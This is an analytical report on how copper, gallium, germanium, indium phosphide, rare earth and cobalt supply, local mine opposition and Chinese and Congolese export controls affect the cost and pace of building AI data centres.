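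A copper surplus now can be followed by a large gap later, since output from old mines will fall and demand should grow. But the size of that gap depends heavily on how fast demand grows. S&P Global's forecast implies that demand will rise by about 2.7% a year. If it rose by 1.5% a year, the rate the ICSG expects for 2026, demand would reach 35 million tonnes in 2040, and the gap would be 3 million tonnes instead of 10 million. Growth in 2026 may be unusually low, partly because copper has been so expensive. If so, high prices are already helping to close the gap.

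Even forecasts for the current year can be wrong about whether there will be a shortage. The ICSG had expected a deficit of 150,000 tonnes in 2026. In April it changed its forecast to a surplus of 96,000 tonnes because demand was growing more slowly and recyclers were producing more (Mining Weekly, *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says*, 2026).

*Acid test* (Els, 2026) quotes the IEA's warning that the outlook for copper supply has "worsened considerably" because of trouble in the market for sulphuric acid, which some mines use to dissolve copper out of the ore. The Middle East produces about a quarter of the world's sulphur, the raw material for the acid, and the conflict there has closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. China then curbed its acid exports in May 2026. Many Congolese mines use acid, so the shortage threatens production in one of the countries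 whose new projects narrowed the IEA's projected supply gap. The shortage had not yet reduced output much by the summer, as world copper production using acid rose by 3.6% in the first seven months of the year.

### Smelters felt the shortage first

The ICSG's surplus is in refined metal, while copper ore is scarce. Mines produced 17.1 million tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, 0.9% less than a year earlier, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Мировое производство рафинированной меди за девять месяцев выросло на 1,4%* (2026). Refined output still grew by 1.4%, partly because output from scrap rose by 3.8%. Consumption grew by about 1%, and the surplus was 222,000 tonnes.

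So far, smelters have absorbed much of the ore shortage. The benchmark fee that miners pay them was $0 a tonne for 2026, the lowest ever agreed, according to the IEA. On the spot market, smelters in effect pay the miners, with one index of Asian fees at minus $272 a tonne of concentrate in October. Smelters can survive this for a while by selling by-products such as gold and sulphuric acid, and while they do, cable factories can still buy copper.

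Smelters cannot do this indefinitely. Outside China they used less than 70% of their capacity in 2025, and some could close if fees stay this low. The ICSG's forecast also depends on a quick recovery at the mines. After such a weak nine months, mine output in the last quarter would have to be about 8% higher than a year earlier to reach the 1.3% growth forecast for 2026. The surplus could be smaller than forecast if smelters close or mines recover more slowly.

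### What copper adds to the cost of AI

On 8 September 2026 copper reached a record of $14,779 a tonne in London, according to Mining Weekly's *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data, tariff clarity* (2026). The copper in a new data centre would cost about $517,000 per megawatt at that price, assuming 35 tonnes per megawatt, the middle of S&P Global's range for most data centres.

Copper's share of the cost depends on what the total includes. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia. At the low end of that range, $50 million per megawatt, copper is 1% of the cost. It is 4% in S&P Global's example of an AI training site, which costs $13 million per megawatt, but that total probably leaves out most of the chips.

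Some announced budgets are lower still. Meta first priced its Louisiana campus, planned for about two gigawatts, at $10 billion. That is $5 million per megawatt, of which copper would be 10%. But the budget cannot have covered everything, because Meta later estimated that the buildings, power and cooling alone would cost about $27 billion.

| Basis of the cost | Cost per megawatt | Copper's share at $14,779 a tonne | Increase if copper doubles |
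|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI site with chips | $50 million | 1% | 1% |
| S&P Global's AI training site | $13 million | 4% | 4% |
| Meta's first Louisiana budget | $5 million | 10% | 10% |

For AI compute, the cost of copper should be compared with the cost of the whole site, including chips, because a building without chips does no computing. On that basis, if the copper price doubled from its record, AI capacity would cost about 1% more. The rise from $11,500 a tonne in December 2025 to the September record added about $115,000 per megawatt, or 0.2%.

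The price of copper would have to rise by about $143,000 a tonne to make the whole site 10% more expensive. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs over $5 million per megawatt, which is also about $143,000 for each of the 35 tonnes of copper used per megawatt. A developer who had to choose between waiting a year and paying ten times the record price for copper should pay.

### One mine, counted in gigawatts

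The Cobre Panamá mine produced about 350,000 tonnes of copper a year before protests and a court ruling closed it. At 35 tonnes per megawatt, that is enough copper for 10 gigawatts of data centres a year, a third of the capacity Epoch AI estimates for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

The world used 28.16 million tonnes of refined copper in 2025, according to Informist's *Global copper market surplus widens to 380,000 tn in 2025* (2026). Cobre Panamá's output would be 1.2% of that. If every buyer lost 1.2% of its copper, developers who had planned to build 30 gigawatts in a year would build about 0.4 gigawatts less.

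The 10-gigawatt figure is almost 27 times as large because it assumes that every missing tonne would have gone to a data centre. Builders, carmakers and electricity companies would have to use as much copper as before while AI companies bore the whole loss. The 0.4-gigawatt figure assumes that everyone loses the same percentage, which isn't realistic either, because the buyers who care least about the price lose least. If AI companies are among those buyers, they lose less than 0.4 gigawatts when the mine closes.

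Local opposition keeps roughly 550,000 tonnes of copper a year off the market. Expressing that loss as data centre capacity can make it look just as alarming, since the copper would equip almost 16 gigawatts of data centres.

### How a higher price shares out the loss

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of −0.2, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 2%. Copper buyers respond little at first, because factories need time to redesign their products, but they respond more over several years.

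If the elasticity of demand is −0.2 and no other mine can make up for the loss of Cobre Panamá, removing 1.2% of the world's copper raises the price by about 6%. At September's record price, that is about $900 a tonne, or $32,000 per megawatt of data centre. If buyers respond only half as much, the price rises by 12%. Either way, the cost of AI capacity rises by about 0.1%.

The same method can roughly estimate the price rise needed to close the gap S&P Global projects for 2040. If each 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.2% and increases supply by 0.2%, the price has to double. If both respond twice as strongly, a 40% rise is enough. If demand responds as in the first case but supply does not respond at all, because local opposition or anything else stops every additional tonne, the price has to almost quadruple.

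These elasticities are only illustrations, and nobody can measure those of 2040, but they show how large a price increase AI companies could absorb. At four times the September record, copper would add about $1.6 million, or 3%, to the $50 million cost of a megawatt. A developer with a fixed budget would build about 3% less, well short of the 10% that would count as a material effect.

Other buyers would have to cut back much more. The easiest cuts are in products where copper is a large part of the cost and can be replaced. Plumbers can fit plastic pipes, and many air conditioners work with aluminium tubing. Landlords can also put off rewiring old buildings. Electric cars are a harder case because they contain 2.9 times as much copper as conventional cars, according to Yergin and colleagues. At the record price, the copper in an electric car with 80 kilograms of it would be worth almost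 $1,200, which matters to a carmaker with thin profits.

Some other buyers respond as little to the price of copper as AI companies do. Yergin and colleagues call investment in new weapons "inelastic" and expect defence demand for copper to triple by 2040. The larger the share of copper that goes to such buyers, the more everyone else has to cut back when supply falls. If half the market does not respond to price, the other half has to use 2% less for every 1% of supply lost, and the price has to rise further to make that happen.

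Many of the people who would go without copper are poor. S&P Global expects developing countries to add as many as two billion air conditioners by 2040, and African countries, with almost a fifth of the world's population, still have to build much of their electricity supply. A family that can barely afford an air conditioner will notice a price rise that makes no difference to an AI company. Blocking a mine could therefore delay electrification in countries not involved in the dispute while barely slowing AI's growth.

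### Copper that AI companies do not buy

An AI company can pay any likely price for the copper in its own building. But it also relies on copper that electricity companies and transformer makers buy, and they may not be able to spend as freely. In much of the United States, a regulator must approve what an electricity company charges its customers, which can take a year or more. A transformer maker may agree on a selling price long before it buys the copper, and if the contract doesn't adjust for changes in the copper price, the maker bears any increase.

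Copper accounts for around 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA. If the price of copper doubled and manufacturers passed on the whole increase, an electricity company with a fixed budget could afford 9–13% less of this equipment. A shortfall of that size in grid equipment could hold back AI significantly, even though the same price rise would add only 1% to the cost of data centres.

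But the budget can grow, because electricity companies often require a large new customer to pay for the substation and lines that serve it. S&P Global's forecast for 2040 has two tonnes of copper in power lines and renewable generation for every three inside data centres. At that ratio, a site with 35 tonnes per megawatt needs about 23 more tonnes per megawatt outside it, worth $345,000 at the record price. If the price of that copper doubled and the AI company paid the whole increase, its costs would rise by another 0.7%.

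AI companies can therefore afford the copper, provided they have a way to pay for it. Paying is simple for a substation that serves a single site, but much harder for a long transmission line or a power station that serves a whole region, because regulators have to decide how much each customer pays. Households oppose higher bills for the sake of data centres, and expensive copper makes that conflict worse. The objection is strongest for this shared infrastructure, although the delay would come mainly from disputes over who pays.

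Copper is also a small enough part of a transformer's price that other problems can easily matter more. The rise in copper's price from December 2025 to the September record would have made transformers and cables only about 3 to 4% more expensive, which is too little to explain waits of several years for a transformer.

### What happened in 2026

Copper reached a record price in 2026, and output fell at several large mines. World mine output fell 1.1% in the first half of the year, and both Chile's state company, Codelco, and Freeport-McMoRan reported double-digit falls, according to *“铜博士”明年初站上15000美元？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. In October the International Copper Study Group (ICSG) lowered its forecasts for mines in Chile, China and Indonesia. Some mines were still recovering from accidents in 2025.

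The world's copper mines ran at 77% of capacity in the first nine months of 2026, down from 80.6% a year earlier, according to ПРАЙМ. At the earlier rate they would have produced about 800,000 tonnes more, roughly twice what opponents kept off the market over the same period. Local opposition explains little of this drop, and the closure of Cobre Panamá explains none of it, because the mine was shut in both years.

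Weak mine output does not fully explain the record price either. Traders expected the United States to put a tariff on imported copper, so they shipped metal there before it could take effect. *US copper build-up intensifies on tariff risk* (Hotter, 2026) reports that about half a million tonnes lay in American warehouses by June. *US tariff threat upends copper surplus as prices test all-time peak* (Smith, 2026) describes how the shipments drained stocks elsewhere and pushed up the price, although analysts saw no global shortage.

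The half-million tonnes were more than the world's surplus for 2025. Copper in a warehouse counts towards a surplus because nobody has used it, but a factory in Germany cannot make cable from metal a trader is holding in New Orleans. Buyers outside the United States could therefore face a shortage in a year when the world produced more copper than it used.

The surplus was also uneven over the year. BigMint's *Copper surplus extends as weak demand offsets supply risk* (2026) gives a surplus of 390,000 tonnes for the first quarter, when Chinese factories close for the Lunar New Year. The ICSG's total for the first nine months was only 222,000 tonnes. Unless the ICSG has revised the first-quarter figure, the world used about 170,000 tonnes more than it produced between April and September, which probably helped push up the price.

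AI may have contributed too. In July the research firm BMI raised its forecast for the average 2026 price to $12,700 a tonne. *BMI hikes copper price forecast 6.7% on supply deficits* (Els, 2026) lists optimism about AI among the reasons, alongside tariffs and supply problems. By October Chile's copper commission expected a higher average of $6.18 a pound, or about $13,600 a tonne, according to 东方财富网's *智利铜业委员会将2026年平均铜价预测上调至每磅6.18美元，2027年为每磅5.95美元* (2026).

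Forecast demand is consistent with the idea that buyers other than data centres cut back first. 网易 reports that the ICSG expects copper use to grow by 2.5% in China in 2026 and to stay almost flat in the rest of the world. The ICSG's outlook for North America weakened, although the United States has more AI data centres than any other country. If those data centres were using more copper, other North American buyers were probably using less. Weak economies could explain that lower use as well as the copper price can, so the evidence is only suggestive.

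Proving that copper was holding back AI would require an example of a data centre that opened late because its suppliers could not get the metal. A late transformer would not be enough evidence, because the factory may have been short of workers, special steel or production capacity. An American developer would find it particularly hard to blame a lack of copper in 2026, because the country's warehouses held half a million tonnes, enough to equip about 14 gigawatts of data centres.

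A developer could still have waited for copper parts. Warehouses hold copper as flat plates of pure metal, but a data centre needs it as cable, busbars and cold plates. If the factories that make those parts are at full capacity, neither spare metal nor another mine would shorten the wait.

The year 2026 was a better test of high prices than of scarcity, because AI companies paid record prices for copper but did not have to compete for it when stocks were almost gone. Stocks could run that low in the 2030s if old mines decline as fast as S&P Global expects and opponents hold back new ones. Prices could then rise far above the 2026 record, and governments might start deciding who gets copper instead of leaving it to the highest bidder.

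## Whether local opposition can cut off gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's government already decides who gets several of the minor metals used in data centres. China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, and since 2023 its commerce ministry has required export licences for more and more of them. People who live near a mine have little influence over the supply of gallium and germanium, because companies produce both as by-products instead of opening mines for them. They have more influence over rare earths, because companies do open mines for those, and local opposition has stopped some of these mines.

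### How refineries recover gallium and germanium

Most gallium comes from bauxite, which contains about 50 grams of it per tonne. The gallium dissolves along with the alumina when a refinery treats the ore. The refinery then crystallises the alumina and reuses the caustic liquor on the next batch, so gallium builds up in the liquor. According to the US Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), refineries usually extract the gallium by ion exchange, passing the liquor over a resin that binds the metal. Zinc works recover a little more from the residues left after leaching roasted zinc ore.

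Refiners recover germanium by leaching the residues of zinc refining or the ash of lignite, a soft brown coal, and precipitating the metal from the solution. According to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), a mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate that contains germanium, and a refinery in Canada recovers the germanium from some of the concentrate.

Blocking a bauxite mine has very little effect on the supply of gallium. The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing about 22,500 tonnes of gallium. Refineries recovered about 900 tonnes in 2025, or 4%, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). At that average rate, a mine that produces 10 million tonnes of bauxite a year accounts for 20 tonnes of gallium. If protesters shut it, its customers would buy bauxite elsewhere, and other refineries could extract some of the gallium they now discard. China makes 99% of the world's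 primary (non-recycled) gallium. It has equipment to produce 1,600 tonnes a year and used little more than half of that capacity in 2025.

Germanium is less evenly spread, and only some zinc ores contain enough to be worth recovering. Protesters who closed the right zinc mine could therefore cut supply noticeably, at least outside China. They would have even more leverage at a refinery, because Tolcin names only six countries that process or recycle germanium commercially.

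### Why a high price brings little extra metal

USGS economists estimate that a 10% price rise increases the supply of gallium by about 4% within a year, and that of germanium by about 7%. The response is limited mostly because both metals are by-products, and how much ore is mined depends on the value of the main product. At the average American import price for 2025, $580 a kilogram, all the gallium in a tonne of bauxite would be worth $29. The same tonne yields about a quarter of a tonne of aluminium, worth over $600, so the gallium would add only about 5%, too little to justify mining more bauxite.

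A refinery could install equipment to recover gallium from the bauxite it already processes, but the investment is risky because Chinese gallium could become cheap again if China relaxed its export controls. Producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped making primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, when Chinese metal was cheap. Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that European customers have been reluctant to sign long-term contracts with a Greek refinery that plans to start production in 2027.

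Smelters also have little reason to spend money on recovering germanium, because its total value is far smaller than zinc's, according to S&P Global (2026). Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* points out that more zinc concentrate does not guarantee more germanium. A Tennessee zinc mine whose concentrate contained germanium suspended work in November 2023. It stayed shut while the average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025.

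If the USGS estimate for germanium were right, a price rise of that size would have doubled supply. Output outside China probably did not double, although the production data are too poor to be sure. Western output could even fall if zinc smelters close, because they would stop producing germanium however high its price. The IEA reports that zinc smelters' fees have turned negative, as have copper smelters' fees.

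### What the metals do in a data centre

AI processors are made of silicon, and gallium is used in the parts around them, but news about these metals often suggests otherwise. A United Nations University article presents China's ban as one on key minerals for computer chips. Lux Research finds that TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which manufacture the most advanced chips, plan to stay with silicon. They put very thin layers of silicon-germanium into some transistors, but each chip contains only a tiny amount of germanium.

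The statistics probably add to the confusion. Integrated circuits account for 73% of American gallium consumption, and Schnebele lists high-performance computers among their uses. But the term "integrated circuit" covers a phone's radio amplifier as well as a processor. Germanium's largest use in the United States is optical fibre, where a small amount in the glass core helps keep light from escaping.

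### Indium phosphide

Among the minor metals and their compounds, the best-documented shortage in AI hardware is of indium phosphide. Silicon can guide and modulate light but cannot generate it efficiently. 许 explains in *“InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告* that even optical systems built on silicon therefore need indium phosphide lasers. AI companies are replacing copper cables with optical links, so they want many more of these lasers. Indium is another by-product, mainly of zinc.

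China put indium phosphide under export control in February 2025, according to Zhou (2026), in *The Material Crunch*. Chen and Mo (2026) report, in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, that AXT, the second-largest maker of the indium phosphide wafers used to build lasers, manufactures most of them in China. AXT received its first export permits only in June 2025 and built up a large backlog of orders. The delays disrupted supplies to two Taiwanese makers of optical products, and the average price of a six-inch wafer rose by 250% to $5,000. In May 2026 the chief executive of Coherent, an American laser maker, flew to China with President Trump's delegation, partly to raise the problem. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told Chen and Mo that indium phosphide was one of several bottlenecks "collectively gating AI data centre buildouts".

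Licences are only part of the problem. Lumentum, another American laser maker, runs five indium phosphide factories and still ships over 30% less than its customers want. Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which together have most of the world's capacity, according to James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, reported in August that China had eased some controls on wafers but the shortage was still severe. In late November, Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still called supply tightly constrained. New factories take two or three years to build, so demand would probably have outrun supply even without the controls.

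Indium is not scarce. A six-inch wafer contains about 45 grams of it, so a million wafers would need 45 tonnes, or roughly 4% of the world's annual refined output. Manufacturing waste would raise that figure, but not enough to make indium scarce. The difficult part is growing the crystals and cutting them into wafers good enough for lasers, so blocking a zinc mine would hardly affect the supply of wafers. *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026) puts China's share at more than 70% of primary indium production but only about 10% of finished wafers. The wafer figure presumably leaves out AXT's Chinese factories.

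### Rare earth mines

Local opponents have a better target in rare earths. China's biggest source, Bayan Obo, also produces iron ore, but most other rare earth mines are run mainly for the rare earths.

Kvanefjeld, in southern Greenland, is one of the largest rare earth deposits outside China. Its Australian owner, then called Greenland Minerals, wanted to dig an open pit a few kilometres from Narsaq, a town of about 1,300 people. The ore also contains uranium, and many residents feared radioactive dust and polluted water. Greenland's parliament had lifted a ban on uranium mining by a single vote in 2013. In April 2021 a party that opposed the mine won the national election, and later that year parliament prohibited the mining of ore with more than 100 parts per million of uranium. Kvanefjeld's ore has roughly three times that concentration. The company has claimed up to $11.5 billion in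 compensation.

The people of Narsaq stopped the mine only because the rest of Greenland voted on it too, and because uranium worried many Greenlanders more than rare earths did. In 2020 the government had licensed Tanbreez, another rare earth project nearby, whose ore contains little uranium.

Norra Kärr, in southern Sweden, is rich in dysprosium and other heavy rare earths, which help magnets stay strong when hot. It lies close to Lake Vättern, which supplies drinking water to about 300,000 people. The authorities granted a mining lease in 2013, and opponents took the case to court. In 2016 the Supreme Administrative Court annulled the lease because officials had not considered how the whole operation would affect its surroundings. The mining inspectorate rejected the application in 2021. The company has since redesigned the project to move the chemical processing far from the lake. Its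 2021 plan would produce about 250 tonnes of dysprosium oxide a year, perhaps a tenth of world output.

Most heavy rare earths come from China and Myanmar, where local people have had much less protection. Miners drill holes in a hillside and pour in ammonium sulphate solution, which washes the rare earths out of the clay and into collecting ponds. The method is cheap, but it contaminates streams and can cause landslides. When China closed many of its polluting mines in the 2010s, the industry expanded across the border into Kachin State in northern Myanmar, which supplied roughly half of the world's heavy rare earths by the early 2020s.

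Villagers in Kachin have sometimes stopped mining projects. In 2023 the Kachin Independence Organisation, which governs part of the state, dropped plans for rare earth mining in Mansi township after residents protested. Fighting had a much larger effect on supply. In October 2024 the organisation's army captured Pangwa, the centre of the industry, and shipments to China fell sharply. They partly recovered in 2025, after the organisation began taxing them. Pollution has also become an international dispute. In 2025 Thai officials found too much arsenic in the Kok River, which flows out of Myanmar, and many people downstream blamed gold and rare earth mines.

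### Separation plants

Local communities also oppose the plants that process rare earths. The ores often contain thorium and uranium, so the first steps of chemical processing can leave radioactive waste near where people live.

In Malaysia, residents of Bukit Merah sued a rare earth plant in 1985 after cases of leukaemia and birth defects in the area, which they attributed to its waste. The High Court ordered the plant to close in 1992. A higher court overturned the order the next year, but the company closed the plant in 1994 anyway, and the clean-up cost about $100 million.

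Many Malaysians remembered Bukit Merah when Lynas, an Australian company, built a much larger plant near Kuantan to process ore from Western Australia. Thousands of people protested, and in November 2012 some marched for two weeks to Kuala Lumpur. Courts refused to stop the plant, and it started up at the end of that year. The government later told Lynas to move the steps that produce radioactive waste out of Malaysia. Lynas built a plant for those steps in Kalgoorlie, Australia, but in 2023 the government relented and let it keep importing the ore concentrate. In effect, the campaign made Lynas build a second plant but did not close the first. The IEA says higher Malaysian output was one reason rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025.

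Blocking a separation plant can restrict supply more than blocking a mine, because one plant can serve several mines. According to the IEA, announced mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. The planned separation plants, mainly in Malaysia and the United States, could handle less than 40,000 tonnes, and the factories that make metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. If opponents stopped a large plant in either country, ore from mines that nobody had opposed would be left without a plant to process it.

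### China's export controls

On 3 July 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences, and the rule took effect on 1 August. On 3 December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States. It added export controls on indium phosphide in February 2025 and required licences for seven heavy rare earths in April. In October 2025 it announced much wider rare earth controls, which would also have covered goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology.

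After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, China suspended the October rules and its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. Both suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the rare earth suspension on 9 November while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal. On 24 November, China also extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

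| Start | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for indium phosphide | In force, partly eased |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven heavy rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, including some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

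The suspensions lift only some of the restrictions. An American company can buy Chinese gallium again, but its supplier still needs a licence. A ban on sales to American military users also remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). S&P Global reports that China also banned germanium exports to Japan in January 2026.

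### What the controls did to prices and production

By April 2026, buyers in Europe were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times the Chinese price for germanium, according to the IEA. Between October 2024 and August 2025, the Chinese price of germanium fell by 23% while Western prices soared. Losing a mine would have made germanium scarce everywhere, but China's export controls left plenty inside the country and too little outside it.

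The price of gallium hardly matters to AI companies. The IEA has estimated that the world's data centres will need gallium equal to 11% of 2024's supply in 2030, or about 93 tonnes. At the 2025 American import price, that would cost $54 million, roughly as much as one megawatt of AI capacity including its chips. If the price rose fivefold, it would cost as much as five megawatts. The increase would matter to individual component makers, but they could pass it on to their customers.

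*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) concludes that American buyers could still get gallium under China's export controls. Reported gallium consumption in the United States fell from 19,700 kilograms in 2022 to 17,800 in 2023, when export licensing began, then recovered to about 19,000 in 2025, although China's export ban covered most of that year. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, and American companies made more of their own wafers.

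The reported consumption figures cannot include the gallium in imported wafers, although Kumar and Kotasthane describe them as including the gallium in wafers. Gallium arsenide is 48% gallium by weight, so the 110,000 kilograms of wafers that the United States imported in 2025 contained about 53,000 kilograms of gallium, far more than the reported consumption. Wafer imports had fallen from 424,000 kilograms in 2022, a much larger change than any in the consumption figures.

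However, the licences do not explain most of that fall, and weaker demand from other industries is a more likely cause. Wafer imports in 2023 totalled 163,000 kilograms. At the 2022 rate, they would have passed that total before the licences took effect in August. China had also supplied less than 5% of America's imported gallium arsenide wafers.

The United States still depended on Chinese gallium even when it bought from Canada, Japan and Germany. Since China produces 99% of the primary metal, those countries must have been selling mostly refined Chinese gallium or recycled scrap. China's ban on exports to the United States didn't stop this trade because other countries could still buy from China and resell. Project Blue attributes a later Chinese crackdown to reports that germanium had reached the United States despite the ban. A ban that also covered resale would be a harder test of US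 supply.

Because of rare earth controls, some carmakers could not get magnets after April 2025 and reduced production or temporarily closed plants. For AI hardware, the clearest effect is the delay to indium phosphide wafers and the optical parts that depend on them. Chen and Mo name companies that waited for wafers, but they do not name any data centre that opened late or any manufacturer that made fewer servers. The delay could have affected data centres without anyone reporting it, since a developer short of optical links may also be waiting for power or memory.

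### What a complete cut-off would cost

In a 2024 study, USGS economists estimated what the United States would lose if China's controls stopped all its net exports of gallium and germanium for a year. This would remove 159 tonnes of gallium, compared with world production of 638 tonnes in 2022, and 35 tonnes of germanium, compared with 210. The economists subtracted from this shortfall the stocks that companies and governments could release, then found the price at which extra production outside China and lower consumption would together make up the rest.

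The gallium estimate uses an elasticity of supply of 0.40 and an elasticity of demand of −0.53. If the new price is r times the old one, the missing share of the market must equal r^0.40 − r^(−0.53). The price therefore rises to a little over 2.5 times its old level, and buyers outside China use 39.5% less gallium. The germanium price rises by only 26% and consumption falls by 5.5%, because other countries have more stocks and production of their own.

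The economists then use a table that shows how much each of 405 American industries buys from the others. They use a computer to find the industry outputs closest to the original levels that require no more gallium than remains. Chipmakers cut production first, and then their customers, such as makers of circuit boards and computers, lose output too. The total loss from gallium is $3.1 billion, or 0.013% of American GDP, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Losing both metals costs $3.4 billion. The higher price of gallium accounts for only 6.1% of the gallium loss. Nearly all the loss comes from goods that factories cannot make, so the metal's low price does little to limit it.

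The $3.4 billion is the modelled cost of ending Chinese exports to the whole world, though people often quote it as the cost of China's ban on sales to the United States. The modelled rise in germanium prices has also turned out to be too small. China exported 7,520 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2025, 79% less than the 36,656 kilograms it exported in the same months of 2023. That fall was smaller than the complete stop in the model, yet the price almost tripled. Speculation, stockpiling and the closed mine in Tennessee probably contributed.

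USGS's later *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) applies a similar method to 84 minerals and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, one country stops supplying the United States for a year and prevents others from reselling its metal there. The economists multiply each loss by the scenario's probability, which they set at 100% where China had already imposed restrictions. The table shows some of the losses before that adjustment.

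| Supply that stops for a year | Loss to American GDP | Industry that loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Samarium from China | $4.5 billion | Missiles and space vehicles |
| Terbium from China | $1.8 billion | Light bulbs |
| Dysprosium from China | $1.6 billion | Audio and video equipment |
| Gallium from China | $1.4 billion | Semiconductors |
| Refined copper from Chile | $0.9 billion | Copper wire and sheet |
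| Germanium from China | $0.8 billion | Semiconductors |
| Indium from China | $0.1 billion | Electronic components |

The gallium loss is less than half the 2024 estimate, probably because the newer scenario cuts off Chinese exports only to America. It is still larger than the loss from refined Chilean copper, even though America imported only about $4 million of gallium metal in 2024.

These models are of limited use for estimating the effect on AI. They use data from 2021 to 2023, before most of the present build-out, and treat each industry as an average of all its products. They estimate the loss from indium at under $100 million, yet indium phosphide has caused the best-documented shortage in AI hardware. If a shortage of indium phosphide lasers left a one-gigawatt site idle for a year, the Carnegie Endowment's figures imply a loss of more than $5 billion at that site alone.

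### A village, a court and a licensing office

These bodies can affect the supply of dysprosium to very different degrees. A village can stop a mine on its own land. When residents of Mansi township did so, miners elsewhere in Kachin kept working, so the world lost only what that area would have produced. A village has more effect if it wins over voters in the rest of the country, as Narsaq did, but even then it can only prevent ore from being mined.

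A court can stop a mine that the government wants. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court did this at Norra Kärr, and the planned production of about 250 tonnes of dysprosium oxide a year did not start. But a court rules only on the case before it, so it cannot choose which factories run short, and a company can submit a better application.

The licensing office in Beijing can hold up exports of existing dysprosium from every separation plant in China, including those that process ore from Myanmar. Carmakers were closing production lines within weeks of the April 2025 rules. Officials can also approve one customer and refuse another, then change those decisions when trade talks go well. Their power is limited because some metal still reaches buyers through other countries and high prices encourage new producers, but no village or court has comparable power over supply. The contrast is greater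 for gallium, since a large bauxite mine accounts for about 2% of supply and China for 99%.

Local opposition can still give China's export licensing office more power, because every rare earth mine or separation plant that opponents stop outside China leaves buyers with one fewer alternative. If the Norra Kärr mine had opened in the late 2010s and someone in Europe had also built a plant to separate its dysprosium, European magnet makers might have had their own source in April 2025.

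## When governments restrict mining and mineral exports

Several governments, including China's, withhold minerals from foreign buyers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo began limiting cobalt exports in 2025 and has since taken more than 40% of what had been the world's cobalt supply off the market. By comparison, opponents of copper mines have kept back about 2% of the world's copper. A government can withhold so much more because one order covers every mine in the country.

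### The tools

When a government nationalises mines, their output depends on how well it invests in them. Chile took over its largest copper mines in 1971, and by 1980 the country was producing about 50% more copper. Zambia took majority control of its mines around the same time, but spent too little on them during decades of low prices. By 2000 its output had fallen by about two-thirds.

A royalty is a payment to the state for each tonne a mine sells. Under their contracts with Chile, lithium producers pay 6.8% on the first $4,000 of the price of a tonne of lithium carbonate, and the rate rises in steps to 40% on anything above $10,000. At a price of $10,000, the company pays $1,372 a tonne, or 14%. At $20,000 it pays $5,372, or 27%, but it keeps over $14,600, so it still has good reason to keep producing. A higher royalty mainly discourages new mines, because a company choosing between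 countries compares how much it would keep in each.

Governments ban exports of raw ore to move refining into their own countries. Miners lose their foreign customers, so the domestic price of ore falls and local smelting becomes more profitable, while refineries abroad pay more. Mines usually cut output until someone builds the smelters.

A quota limits how much companies may mine or export. It raises the price by making the metal scarce, but does little to move refining into the country. Cancelling a licence stops a single mine, as happened with Cobre Panamá in Panama, and may deter investors from other mines.

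### Congo's cobalt

Most Congolese cobalt comes from copper mines. Companies expanded these mines in the early 2020s and produced more cobalt than the world wanted, so the price fell to its lowest level in about nine years. In February 2025 the government banned all cobalt exports. Eight months later it replaced the ban with quotas. *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026) puts the quotas at 96,600 tonnes a year.

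The ban quickly cut Congo's cobalt exports, to only 1,085 tonnes in the second quarter of 2025, according to *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market. Exports recovered only partly under the quotas. They totaled 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, 58% less than in the same months of 2024, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

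The IEA reports that cobalt prices rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because of the restrictions. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the partly processed form that Congo mainly exports, more than quadrupled, probably because the refineries that depend on it had no other source. The IEA now expects cobalt supply to fall over 25% short of demand in 2035, compared with the gap of just over 15% it forecast a year earlier.

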